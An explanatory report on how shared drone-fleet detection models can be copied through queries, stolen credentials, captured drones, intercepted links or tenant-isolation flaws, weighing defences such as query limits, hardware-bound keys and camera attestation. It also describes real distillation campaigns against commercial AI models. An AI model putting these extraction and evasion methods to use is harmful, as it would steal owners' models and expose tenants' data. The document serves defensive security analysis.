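# Model extraction risk in shared drone-fleet inference services

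## Shared drone-fleet inference and model extraction

In shared drone-fleet inference, many drones send camera images to one machine-learning model on a server and act on its answers. Inference means running a trained model on new input to get an answer. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Model extraction means making a working copy of a model, or recovering its weights, without the owner's permission. A shared service is difficult to protect because it has to answer its customers. Each image a customer submits can be paired with the model's answer, and enough of these pairs can be used to train another model.

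Some people who design and study such systems would keep the model on a central server, others on the drone, and others on a computer near the drones or split across two machines. There is also a reasonable argument that copying a model by querying it is a small risk. The evidence applies to drones only indirectly, since most published experiments copied street-scene detectors, image classifiers or language models.

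### From camera frame to answer

Suppose a drone is patrolling a rail yard and its operator wants to know about people and vehicles near the tracks. The drone compresses a camera frame and sends it, with a key that identifies the sender, by radio to a ground station or over the mobile network. The frame arrives at a gateway, a server that checks identity and limits before a query reaches the model. A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer returned. The gateway uses the key to look up the tenant, which is one customer or unit whose drones use the shared service. If the tenant is still within its allowance, the gateway passes the frame on.

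The model is an object detector. It computes many candidate boxes and gives each one a confidence score for every class of object it can detect. The server discards low-scoring boxes, merges boxes that fall on the same object, and returns the rest. Auterion's *Object Detection API*, a guide for developers of drone software, shows what such a response is likely to contain. For each object, the response gives the centre and size of a box in pixels, a class number, a confidence score, and a track number that links the object to its appearances in other frames. The guide covers detectors that run on board, but a remote detector would probably return similar data. The confidence score matters a good deal to anyone trying to copy the model.

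The answer then goes to the person or system that requested it, usually a fleet management system. Operators use this software to plan flights, watch live video, steer drones remotely and file the results. One example is FlightHub 2, from the drone maker DJI. In the version that DJI (2025) describes, one person can control several drones with a mouse and keyboard, and can schedule flights that run and upload their data unattended. The system can also count vehicles or boats. When it detects a target, it sounds an alert and logs the object's type, location and time along with the picture, so the log amounts to an archive of images with a model's answers attached.

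Operators can save money and weight by sharing one model instead of putting a detector on every drone. A single large computer that serves a whole fleet can cost less than a capable computer in every airframe, and commercial prediction services can reduce the expense further. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes how cloud providers typically charge by the query and run the hardware themselves, so the customer needs neither servers nor deep expertise. On a small drone, a computer that runs a large detector quickly also reduces flight time because it needs power and cooling.

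A shared server also makes models easier to update. DJI's *Intelligent Computing Platform*, a page for outside developers, describes how to put a model on the aircraft. The developer trains the model, uploads it to DJI's platform, has it quantised (its numbers rounded so that it fits a small chip) and sends it to specified drones. With a shared server, the operator replaces one model on one machine, and every drone uses the new version from its next frame. The drawbacks of sharing are that drones depend on the link and their requests may have to queue at the server. Managing the queue is a scheduling problem with its own research literature.

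### What actually runs remotely

Less detection happens on distant servers than the word "cloud" suggests, and sellers are often vague about it.

DJI hosts FlightHub 2 on servers in Virginia, with more to follow elsewhere, and also sells a version that organisations can install on their own isolated network. It does not say where each of the system's detectors runs. A release note from a reseller, heliguy's *DJI FlightHub 2 update* (2025), lists warnings from "cloud-based intelligent algorithms", so at least some detection is evidently remote. According to DJI (2026), recognition on automated routes used to cover only fixed categories such as people, vehicles and vessels, or whatever a third party's onboard algorithm could find. FlightHub 2 now also uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to look for things outside those categories. DJI does say that it provides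 no cloud inference platform for outside developers, so a developer who wants remote detection has to find a server elsewhere.

Sense Aeronautics, a video-analytics company, has done this, and its service comes closest to the arrangement at issue here. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade site, the operator opens a web page, enters one key from Sense and one from FlightHub 2, picks a project, a drone and a camera, and starts forwarding. Video travels from the drone to DJI's cloud, then to Sense's cloud for analysis, and the processed video returns to the operator's screen. The site's supplier listing *Cutting-Edge AI-powered Drone Video Analytics Solutions for Object Detection* claims that the system can handle any number of streams and suits drone fleets, but this is marketing copy and includes no measurements. Another of the site's listings, *Sense Aeronautics*, states that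 Sense's detectors can also run on the drone or at the ground station.

FlytBase, which sells software for drones that live in docking stations, takes the opposite approach. Its *Power Your Site with AI-Driven Drone Autonomy* says that cloud analysis delays alerts where bandwidth is poor and causes compliance trouble in regulated industries. The company's product AI-R runs the detector on an edge server, a computer near the drones that may sit in a trailer, a server room or the dock's own equipment box. Only the results go to the cloud. In *AI-R's Partner Ecosystem*, Sreekumar writes for FlytBase that this cuts raw data transfers from 200 gigabytes to one or two, on links that may cap uploads at 20 to 30 gigabytes a day. These are the vendor's figures, and the page gives no test to support them, but transfers surely do fall, because boxes and labels take up far less space than video.

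Many services combine onboard and cloud processing. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that Percepto's drones can analyse images on board during flight, and that the raw data goes to the cloud for processing after landing. When detection helps steer the aircraft, there is good reason to run the model on or near it. For example, one application on DJI's developer page runs on the drone's own chip and finds power poles to help the drone navigate along a distribution line. A central detector that serves a whole fleet in real time is therefore only one of several arrangements in commercial use.

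### Copying the behaviour and taking the weights

The word "extraction" covers two rather different thefts. In one, the thief takes the weights. That might mean copying a file from a server, reading the memory of a captured machine, or working from a side channel, which is information leaked by hardware as it computes, such as timing, power use or radio emission. A thief who gets the complete weights has the model itself, identical in every answer. In the other kind of theft, the thief never touches the weights and reproduces only the behaviour. The thief puts questions to the target model, the one being copied, and trains a substitute model on its answers. (The line is not perfectly sharp, since some attackers use queries to work out exact weights.)

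Researchers have studied how to copy models by querying them for about a decade. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by the same group, cites a 2016 paper by Tramèr and others for the basic danger that a paid prediction service gives attackers a lot of information for closely copying its model when it returns confidence scores along with its labels.

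The procedure is short. The attacker collects images, from flights or from a public dataset. The attacker sends them to the service and stores each image with its answer. Then the attacker trains a model of their own until its answers match the stored ones. In the notation of the survey, if M is the target and x_1 to x_N are the images, the attacker first builds the dataset

D = {(x_1, M(x_1)), …, (x_N, M(x_N))}, with N ≤ B

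where B is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make or afford. The substitute M′ is then the model f′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

ℓ(f′(x_1), M(x_1)) + … + ℓ(f′(x_N), M(x_N))

Here ℓ is a loss function, whose value grows as two answers differ more. For a detector, it has to penalise misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. The sum does not include the true contents of the images, because the target's outputs serve as the labels. Nobody has to draw boxes by hand, which is normally a slow and expensive part of building a detector, but the substitute also learns the target's mistakes.

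Zhao and colleagues describe iterative attacks, in which the attacker uses early answers to choose later images and so needs fewer of them. Confidence scores also help the attacker, because an answer such as "vehicle, 0.54" reveals that the image lies near the edge of what the model accepts. Ordinary product features can expose more of this information. FlytBase's release note *AI-R* (2025) introduces a slider that lets users set the confidence threshold anywhere from 0 to 100%, to help them find small or distant objects. On a shared remote service, an attacker would set such a slider near zero to collect the model's least confident guesses as well.

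How good a substitute model is depends on whether it is compared with the correct answers or with the target model's answers. Task accuracy is how often a model is right, while fidelity is how often the substitute gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Suppose the target decides whether each of 100 frames contains a vehicle and gets 90 right. A substitute that also gets 90 right but errs on ten different frames is as accurate as the target, but it disagrees with the target on 20 frames, so its fidelity is 80%. A second substitute that repeats all ten of the target's mistakes and adds five of its own has an accuracy of only 85% but a fidelity of 95%.

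Whether an attacker prefers accuracy or fidelity depends on their goal. A rival company that wants a detector to sell will want accuracy. Someone who wants to drive a truck past the fleet undetected will want fidelity, because they can use a faithful copy to test adversarial examples in private. These are inputs altered so that a model makes errors. The attacker can keep those that fool the copy, hoping they will also fool the original. Zhao and colleagues link model extraction to adversarial examples for self-driving cars, citing work on reconstructing object detectors from their outputs alone and on altered traffic signs.

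Detectors return boxes, so researchers need a rule for when a box is correct. The standard accuracy score, mAP@50, counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The score then averages results over the kinds of object. Researchers can measure fidelity with the same calculation by using the target model's boxes in place of the true ones.

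### An example fleet and five footholds

The example here is a hypothetical fleet of 200 drones shared by five tenants, with 40 drones each. All of them use one shared detector on a central server. Each drone flies three hours a day and sends one frame every two seconds, which comes to 5,400 frames a day per drone and 1.08 million for the fleet. This frame rate is modest, since a service like Sense's receives continuous video.

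The closest published threat model concerns road vehicles. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight kinds of attack on a car's vision system, including model extraction, side-channel attacks and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone gets onto the link between two machines. Applying the same reasoning to the invented fleet gives five positions from which an attacker could copy the detector.

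| Foothold | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can send |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest tenant | Answers to its own 40 drones' frames | Any image the gateway accepts, up to the tenant's limit |
| Stolen credentials | Answers to the thief's own queries, plus any stored frames and results the account can open | Any image the gateway accepts, until someone revokes the key |
| Captured drone | Frames, answers and keys in its memory, and the weights if it carries a model | Images under one drone's identity, until the operator blocks it |
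| Compromised edge server | All frames and answers that pass through it, and possibly the weights | Any image, straight to a model on that machine |
| Intercepted link | Frames and answers in transit, if the attacker can read them | Nothing when only listening; altered frames or answers from a position in the middle |

The dishonest tenant is in the best position to extract the model because it has genuine keys and 40 cameras to gather images. Unless the gateway can distinguish live frames from stored files, the tenant can also submit images from a disk, chosen for their value in training the substitute model.

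An outsider with stolen credentials is in much the same position. In the Sense integration, the browser stores both keys so that the operator enters them only once. Unmanned Systems Technology describes the storage as secure, but an intruder who controls the operator's computer may well be able to use the keys. heliguy reports that organisations using FlightHub 2 can now require a one-time code at login. This is a sensible defence against stolen passwords, but it may not stop someone using a stolen key, because programs that use keys may never go through the login page.

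A captured drone is less useful for model extraction when the model runs elsewhere, because the drone makes 5,400 queries a day at its normal rate and its owner knows it is missing. If the drone carries the model, the thief may be able to read out the weights, in which case the number of queries hardly matters.

The example fleet's detector runs on a central server, so an edge server would be involved only if the operator moved the model closer to the drones. An intruder on that edge server could bypass the gateway's limits. Zhao and colleagues associate edge computing with physical access, power analysis, radio emissions and timing attacks. They note that attackers at the edge often know part of the model's design or training data, whereas attackers on a cloud service mostly see only inputs and outputs. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data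 secret from the machine's owner or other users, may prevent an intruder from reading the weights.

Unlike the other attackers, an eavesdropper on a link does not need to send queries. Other people's drones supply both the images and the answers, so the attack adds no unusual traffic at the gateway. However, the eavesdropper cannot choose the images, and sound encryption prevents the attack. Encryption does not protect streams that operators share themselves. DJI lets FlightHub 2 users share live video through a link or QR code with people who have no access to the platform. If the shared video shows the detector's boxes, anyone with the link can record frames and answers together without breaking into anything.

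## The case for keeping the model on a central server

Supporters of a central server point out that drones crash, run out of battery over forests and, in wartime, are recovered by the enemy. If the model runs on a server, whoever finds a drone gets only its camera, radio and key, while the weights stay in a building the owner can lock.

A case from Ukraine gives some idea of the risk of storing models on drones. In July 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), wreckage from this and other Molniya strikes contained an unencrypted Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run models on board. Ukrainian officials said they could read its contents, including terrain images used for navigation and the program that picked out targets. They did not mention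 copying any weights, though weights stored in the same way would presumably have been just as readable. The case is limited evidence about drones in general, because encryption might have kept the investigators out, and the wreckage held no radio antennas, so a drone of this kind could not have used a remote model anyway.

An operator with a central server can also cut off a lost drone. The gateway keeps a list of valid keys, and once the operator removes a key, the gateway stops answering frames sent with it. Whoever has the drone keeps any frames and answers in its memory. The operator cannot revoke weights stored on a drone. Someone who has copied them can run the model for years on a computer that never connects to the fleet, and the owner will have no record of it.

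A central server's gateway can log who sent each image, when, from which drone, and what the model returned. If a suspiciously similar detector later appears on the market, the owner can look for a customer who received enough answers to train it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of making over 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so distillation without permission is a form of model extraction.) Anthropic traced each campaign to a laboratory by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and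 the laboratories had already collected the exchanges. Still, an owner whose model runs on other people's hardware would not have had these records to compare.

The query log needs protection too. A complete log contains each image and the model's answer, so anyone who steals it can train a substitute model without sending a query. The operator could store a short fingerprint of each image instead of the image, but would then have less evidence for an investigation.

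The last advantage is that every frame passes through one gateway, where the operator can set policy for the whole fleet. The policy might cover which version of the model a tenant uses, which kinds of object it can search for, and how many frames it can send. When the owner learns of a new attack, they change the rules in one place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic added software that looks for attack patterns in traffic, tools for spotting accounts that act together, and stricter checks on types of account it considered high-risk. Anthropic could do all of this without touching its customers' machines.

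### What centralising gains and concentrates

Andreas Hellander, an associate professor at Uppsala University, makes a similar point about policy, although he is also chief executive of Scaleout, which sells software for training and running models on computers near the sensors. In TechRadar's interview about military systems, *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he says centralisation provides "a clear place to enforce security, model approval and command policy". It also gives commanders a consistent picture of operations and plenty of computing power, which helps them coordinate and supply forces across a theatre.

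Hellander objects that centralisation concentrates risk, because losing one link or facility can remove a disproportionate share of what the force can do. Large or classified datasets may also be slow to move to the centre, and sometimes the rules or the network make it impossible. A distributed system analyses data close to the sensor, so answers arrive sooner and local functions continue when the link fails. However, each unit may then act on its own partial or stale picture. He calls it risky to choose targets that way, and adds that a sensible local decision about supplies may be a poor one for the wider force. He thinks the best design is usually a hybrid, with central coordination when the link is up and clearly bounded local capability when it is down.

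Hellander discusses resilience here and does not mention model extraction, but his hybrid is a problem for anyone who favours a central server for security. In Scaleout's design, a node that loses its connection keeps running its last approved model, so it has the weights. An operator who adopts the hybrid for reliability can therefore no longer promise that the weights stay off the drones. The operator could put a smaller, less valuable model on the drone as a backup, but it would presumably detect less.

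A drone that relies on a central server for detection, with no backup, loses its detector when the link drops. Hellander says a disconnected drone may continue a bounded task, return, hold its position or land, depending on the mission. Without a detector, it can still do all of these except continue a task that requires detection. This may be tolerable for a rail-yard patrol. The strongest security argument for a central server therefore applies mainly to fleets that can do without detection while disconnected.

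Hellander's concern about concentration also applies to secrets. A central server may hold the model, the images and query logs of all five tenants in the example fleet, and the list of valid keys. An intruder who breaks into it gets far more than anyone could recover from a single drone.

### One target for every tenant

A central server still has to answer customers' queries, and those answers can expose protected information even if no one breaks in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a 2026 campaign in which people extracted a language model's protected reasoning, its internal record of how it works through a task. They did this by manipulating their own interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

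A shared drone service makes this kind of access grow with the fleet. All five tenants in the example query the same detector, M. Let D_k be the set of images and answers that tenant k has collected. Since M produced every answer, the sets fit together into one larger training set:

D_1 ∪ D_2 ∪ D_3 ∪ D_4 ∪ D_5

Two colluding tenants have about twice as much data on M as either has alone. Their images are probably also more varied, since one tenant may inspect railways while another watches a harbour. An outsider who has stolen keys from several tenants benefits in the same way.

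The operator can respond by giving each tenant its own model, M_1 to M_5. The answers the harbour tenant receives then come from M_2 and reveal much less about M_1, the railway tenant's model. If someone extracts M_2, the other four tenants lose little.

Separate models undo much of the saving that led the operator to share. The server has to hold five sets of weights and can no longer process frames from different tenants in one batch. Engineers have to test and install each update five times. A model trained only on one tenant's images may also be worse, particularly at recognizing rare objects. Training one large base model and giving each tenant a small adjustment of its own would keep more of the saving, but the five models would then behave alike on most images, and the pooled answers would be useful to an attacker again.

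Separate models also don't prevent a dishonest tenant from making a free copy of the model it already rents, or an intruder on the central server from taking all five.

### What a query limit should count

Limiting queries can slow an extraction, but the limit has to be high because drones normally send so many. A drone in the example fleet sends 5,400 frames on an ordinary day, and its tenant will want room for longer flights, faster frame rates and emergencies. If the operator sets the limit at twice the ordinary rate, a dishonest tenant can add one specially chosen image for every genuine frame without exceeding it. A tighter limit would make it more likely that a drone reaches the limit and stops getting answers in mid-flight.

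A limit on each drone also does not restrict a tenant's total, since a tenant with 40 drones has 40 allowances. An attacker can multiply allowances in the same way by using many accounts. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported had been spread evenly over the 24,000 accounts, each account would have made fewer than 700, and a limit of a few thousand per account would not have affected the attack. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that new accounts replaced the banned ones, and that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

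Attackers can also spread their queries across different sellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese companies reached American language models through the developers' own interfaces, other cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

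A drone fleet is harder to join in bulk than a chat service. A new tenant probably has to sign a contract and register its aircraft, so 24,000 fraudulent tenants are not a realistic worry. But companies often let customers try a product before buying it. A trial account with Pudu Robotics, which makes delivery robots for restaurants and offices, was enough to get a working access token for its robot control software, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber.

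The operator can limit queries per drone and per tenant. A limit on each drone is worth having because it catches a stolen key being used to send more frames than one aircraft could. A limit on each tenant should be lower than the sum of its drones' limits, on the assumption that 40 drones will rarely all be busy at once. That assumption fails during a flood or a search for a missing person, so somebody has to be on call to raise the limit.

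The operator can also count all answers from one set of weights, across every tenant, product and reseller, and set a limit on the total. Colluding tenants cannot evade this limit by dividing the work. However, it is unclear what the operator should do when the fleet reaches it. Switching off detection for all five tenants would be absurd, and would give any one of them an easy way to disrupt the others. The limit would probably have to serve as a signal to investigate or to replace the model early.

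The gateway should count images rather than requests. The researcher BobDaHacker reports in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* that Pudu's service accepted up to 20,000 shop identifiers in a single request for robots' call histories and did not limit the rate of requests. An image detector that accepts batches has the same weakness if its gateway counts a batch as one request.

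Query limits usually reset every day or month, but an attacker can keep the answers from every period, so the limits slow extraction without capping the total. To cap it, the operator would have to count each tenant's queries over the whole life of the model, and a long-standing honest customer would eventually reach the cap. The owner could instead retrain the model often, so that old answers describe an outdated version, but the attacker would still have a decent copy of that version, which may be good enough.

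None of these limits stops an eavesdropper, or an intruder on an edge server who can bypass the gateway.

### Keys on two hundred aircraft

The limits also depend on the gateway identifying who sends each query. It does this by checking keys, which in a drone fleet are stored on aircraft, ground stations, phones and laptops, many of them outdoors and unattended.

In a competition at the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, contestants received a copy of the storage from a drone running ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot. The storage contained the secret that the drone and its ground station use to sign their messages (kore, 2026, *AEROSPACE VILLAGE STARPWN CTF Defcon 34*). Anyone who recovers that secret can pose as the ground station. This was an exercise, not an attack on a working fleet, but it shows why an operator should not rely on a key in ordinary storage once a drone is missing.

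The risk is greater when a manufacturer puts the same secret in every unit. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), sixteen DJI drone models shared the credentials for a file service on the aircraft. Someone connected to the drone's internal network or USB port could use them to fill the storage and stop the drone from writing flight records. The flaw gave no access to DJI's cloud, so it would not have helped anyone query a remote model. It does suggest that fleet operators should not assume that each drone has unique credentials, even when it comes from the largest manufacturer.

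The usual remedy is to bind each drone's identity to its hardware. A secure chip in the drone generates a private key and never releases it. When the drone connects, the gateway sends a random number, which the chip signs with the private key. The gateway then checks the signature against a public key that the operator registered earlier. A thief who copies the drone's storage can't impersonate the drone, because the private key is kept only in the chip.

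Somebody has to pay for the chips, record which tenant each chip belongs to, and re-register drones after repairs. Older aircraft may have no suitable chip. Hellander lists safe software updates across a mixed fleet among the hardest constraints on this kind of project, and changing how every drone identifies itself would require many such updates.

A captured drone is still a risk even with hardware-bound identity. The thief cannot copy the key, but can use the drone's own computer to get requests signed, at least until the operator blocks that drone. Hardware-bound identity does nothing to stop a dishonest tenant, who has 40 genuine drones, each with its own genuine chip.

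Short-lived credentials limit the damage from an unnoticed theft. After a drone proves its identity, the gateway issues a token that works for, say, ten minutes, and then the drone must prove its identity again. At the example fleet's normal rate, a thief who copied the token could send at most 300 frames before it expired, whereas a permanent key would work until someone revoked it.

The drawback is that drones now depend on the server that issues the tokens. If it fails, the whole fleet loses access to the detector within ten minutes, even though the detector is still running. A drone that has been out of contact behind a hill also has to renew its token before it can get an answer. Longer-lived tokens reduce both problems but give a thief more time to use a stolen one. Short lifetimes help mainly against people who copied a token and left, because a thief who controls the operator's laptop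 can wait for each new token to arrive.

### Choosing the images

Attackers need fewer queries to copy the model when they choose the images they send, which is easy if the gateway accepts saved images as well as live frames.

One defense is to accept images only from attested cameras. A secure chip in the camera signs each frame, together with the time and a serial number, as it leaves the sensor. The gateway rejects any frame with a missing or invalid signature, and any frame it has already received. Pictures from a disk have no signature, so this blocks the most convenient way for a dishonest tenant or someone with stolen credentials to extract the model.

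Such a system would be expensive to introduce because the operator would have to replace cameras that cannot sign. Tenants could also no longer attach whichever camera suits the job. If any machine between the camera and the gateway crops or recompresses the picture, the signature no longer matches it. That could rule out arrangements like the Sense integration, in which video passes through DJI's cloud on its way to the detector, unless DJI's servers leave the signed data untouched. Honest tenants would also be unable to submit old footage for a second look after an incident.

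An attacker can also get around attestation fairly easily. The signature proves that a certain camera recorded a frame at a certain time, but not what was in front of the lens. An attacker can show the camera a series of pictures on a screen, lay printed pictures on the ground, or park vehicles in whatever arrangement they want to test. A dishonest tenant can do this indoors with a drone that never takes off. Someone who has captured a drone can do the same until the operator blocks it.

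Staging images on a screen makes the attacker's work harder, because glare, blur and slightly wrong colours in the photograph make the answers less reliable as labels for the original pictures. This probably matters most to an attacker testing adversarial examples with very small changes to individual pixels, since a camera tends to lose such changes. It may matter little to someone who wants an ordinary substitute detector, because they can train it on the frames the camera recorded, and a detector for drones has to handle imperfect camera images anyway.

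The gateway could compare each frame with the drone's reported position, height and speed, and reject frames from aircraft that aren't flying. But this flight data needs attestation as well, or the attacker will fake it to match the frames.

### Failures of tenant isolation

So far, each tenant has been able to see only its own answers. Whether that holds depends on how carefully the operator has separated the tenants, and several companies that run fleets of connected machines have made mistakes in separating theirs.

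In *DJI Drone Vulnerability*, Vanunu, Barda and Zaikin (2018) of the security company Check Point reported that DJI identified users by a single cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores after login. An attacker could plant a link on DJI's public forum that stole the cookie from anyone who clicked on it, then use the cookie to enter the victim's web account, mobile app data and FlightHub account.

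FlightHub's login did not issue an access ticket for the cookie alone, so the researchers requested a ticket for DJI's online shop, which FlightHub accepted. An intruder in an administrator's account could watch live camera views and download stored flight records, and the administrator would have received no warning. DJI fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used it. The flaw exposed drone data, but there is no sign that it exposed a model. A service that includes a detector should at least reject tickets issued for other services.

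A more serious isolation failure became public in early 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he wrote a program to connect to DJI's servers. About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded to the program, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that the vacuums send messages to a central server called a broker, which sorts them into channels that programs can subscribe to. DJI's broker checked that Azdoufal had a valid token, but not which vacuums the token was for. The encryption worked as intended, but it did not help because the broker itself was sending the messages to the wrong person.

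Azdoufal could reach camera feeds, sound and floor plans from strangers' homes. He could also steer the machines, according to Sims in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*. That total includes power stations on the same system. DJI told DroneDJ that it had found the flaw itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Again, the flaw exposed data and control, and none of these accounts mentions a model.

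Yarbo, which makes robots for mowing lawns and other yard work, had a similar problem. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that Yarbo's phone app contained the same credentials for every user and robot. Anyone who extracted them could read live data from the worldwide fleet. They could also send commands to any robot using its serial number, which was in the data. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws. However, Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that the researcher Andreas Makris had already made his own mower run him over to demonstrate that he could hijack the robots.

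Taking the shared credentials out of the app would not have solved Yarbo's problem. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), any single compromised credential could still have opened the whole fleet, because the cloud did not check permissions for each device. Hardware-bound keys and ten-minute tokens would not have solved it either. They establish who is connecting, but a server that never checks what that person is allowed to see will give even an honest customer everyone's data.

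Such a flaw would matter in the example fleet if the detector's answers and the frames travelled through a broker like DJI's. A dishonest tenant could subscribe to the other four tenants' channels and collect five times as many pairs of images and answers as its own drones produce. It would send the model no extra queries, so the operator's query limits would not apply, however well chosen. If the flaw also gave control of the devices, as it did at DJI and Yarbo, the tenant could point the other tenants' cameras at whatever it wanted labelled.

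The central design also made these flaws quicker to repair. DJI fixed the Romo flaw on its own servers, so owners did not have to update their vacuums. Yarbo likewise set its servers to check permissions without any action by users, although it also recommended updating the app. If the same mistake had been in software on each machine, some owners would probably never have installed the fix.

An operator can test for this kind of flaw with little effort by logging in as one tenant and trying to read another tenant's channels. Returning each answer only over the connection that delivered the frame would be safer still, because there would be no shared channel to subscribe to. But if a tenant wanted the same answer to appear on a pilot's tablet, a control-room screen and an alarm system at once, it would have to pass the answer on itself, or the operator would have to grant each device permission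 separately.

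## The case for running the model on the drone

If each drone runs its own detector, there is no remote query service to abuse. An outsider can't use a stolen key to query the model, and the operator doesn't have to set a query limit that a legitimate drone might reach in mid-flight. An eavesdropper can still collect the detector's outputs if the drones send back video with its boxes drawn on it.

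An onboard detector also keeps working when the link fails, for example when a civilian drone flies behind a hill. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, starts from the premise that drones in combat will often have poor internet access or none, and that an enemy can jam or exploit the links on which remote models depend. Onboard software can help with navigation too. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that, when lost, can recognise landmarks such as crossroads and use them to update its position. Russia's V2U attack drone matches live camera frames against stored pictures of the terrain for the same purpose, according to DroneXL.

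Running the model on the drone also gives faster answers, because frames don't have to travel to a server and back. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres while it waits half a second for a server, but only 60 centimetres while it waits 30 milliseconds for an onboard model. This difference matters a good deal when the drone has to avoid a cable, but hardly at all when it is counting vehicles in a rail yard.

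The security argument is strongest when one organisation owns the model and flies every drone itself. In the example fleet, five tenants share one detector, so running it on board means giving each tenant 40 copies. A dishonest tenant could then take a drone into a workshop and try to read the model from its storage, instead of patiently querying a server within the server's query limits.

### Scaleout's demonstrations

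Scaleout, the Swedish company that Hellander runs, demonstrated onboard detection several times in 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports on three of these demonstrations, relying largely on the company's own accounts.

In one test at Karlskoga in Sweden, a drone flew over snow at −18 °C with a small object detector called YOLOv8 Nano. The detector ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-cost Nvidia computer that hobbyists can buy. The company Scaleout claims that the detector processed 30 frames a second with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, while the drone flew at around 20 metres a second and covered a range of 5 kilometres. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures, and they don't measure how often the detector was right.

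Another test used a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then attacks it. The drone found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, about 200 of them spent searching, and needed no communication with the ground. A pilot stood by in case something went wrong.

The third test, for the Swedish Air Force, was about losing the link. Scaleout set up two computers on the ground, one at an air base and one in a laboratory in Uppsala, and ran the management software in the cloud. It weakened the Uppsala computer's connection and then cut it. According to the company, that computer kept detecting objects at the full frame rate and stored the results, then sent the backlog in order of priority when the link returned. This is decent evidence that the software tolerates disconnection,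 but the test did not disconnect a computer in flight.

### Which models fit on a drone

A modern drone can easily run a small detection model. CRA's *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on the future of drone computing, finds that drones' weight and power demands have fallen and that small processors away from data centres can now run AI efficiently. CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, an older report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes onboard chips as orders of magnitude slower than the processors used for the best models, and too slow for many uses, but hardware has improved since then.

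GovAI is more cautious because it studied general-purpose AI, large models that can handle many different tasks. More capable models need more computing power, and so a heavier, more expensive chip that uses more electricity. They are also too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks, and the best current models need too much memory to fit on drones. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years, assuming that current hardware limits and efficiency trends continue. The estimate does not cover whether those models would be fast and reliable enough to be useful.

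Even small models can be difficult to move onto a drone. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small language models on questions about drone missions, first on a Mac and then on a drone's computer, where they ran roughly 12 to 17 times slower. Of four models designed for making decisions, three never answered a question on the drone's computer, each for a different reason unrelated to its size. The same model file also gave some different answers on the two machines. A thief who runs stolen weights on different hardware may therefore not reproduce the original model's behavior exactly, though the copy would presumably be close.

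The companies that own the best models may also refuse to put them on drones. GovAI notes that leading American AI companies keep their weights private and may not allow local deployment in combat zones, because someone could steal the weights. An operator could instead use an open-weight model, whose weights are already public, but GovAI says the best of these come from China, which is a problem for the US military. An operator that has trained an open-weight model further on its own images also still has weights to protect.

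GovAI expects militaries to run the most capable models remotely or on a few large, expensive aircraft, and to put narrower models on cheap drones. This would also help protect against theft, since the drones most likely to be lost would carry the least valuable models.

### The Molniya wreckage

The Molniya case showed that investigators can read terrain images and targeting code from an unencrypted onboard computer. The New York Times reported the investigators' findings about the strike of 6 July 2026, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that report.

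It is unclear whether they recovered the model's weights, and none of the three accounts cited here reports that anyone copied them. Meduza mentions only images and code. The Ukrainian site dev.ua refers to "code with target templates", which could mean a trained model, a set of reference pictures or little more than a list of objects. DroneXL writes that the code showed a propane-tank classifier, but this seems to be its own interpretation of what the officials said.

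Investigators may get many chances to examine captured drones. Meduza reports that some of the Russian AI drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and that Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of these with their Nvidia computers inside. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian investigators have found the same type of computer in three other Russian weapons: the V2U, a version of the Shahed drone and a cruise missile. It also quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. If the Molniya carries a network developed that way, a captured drone of either type may help Ukraine understand the other.

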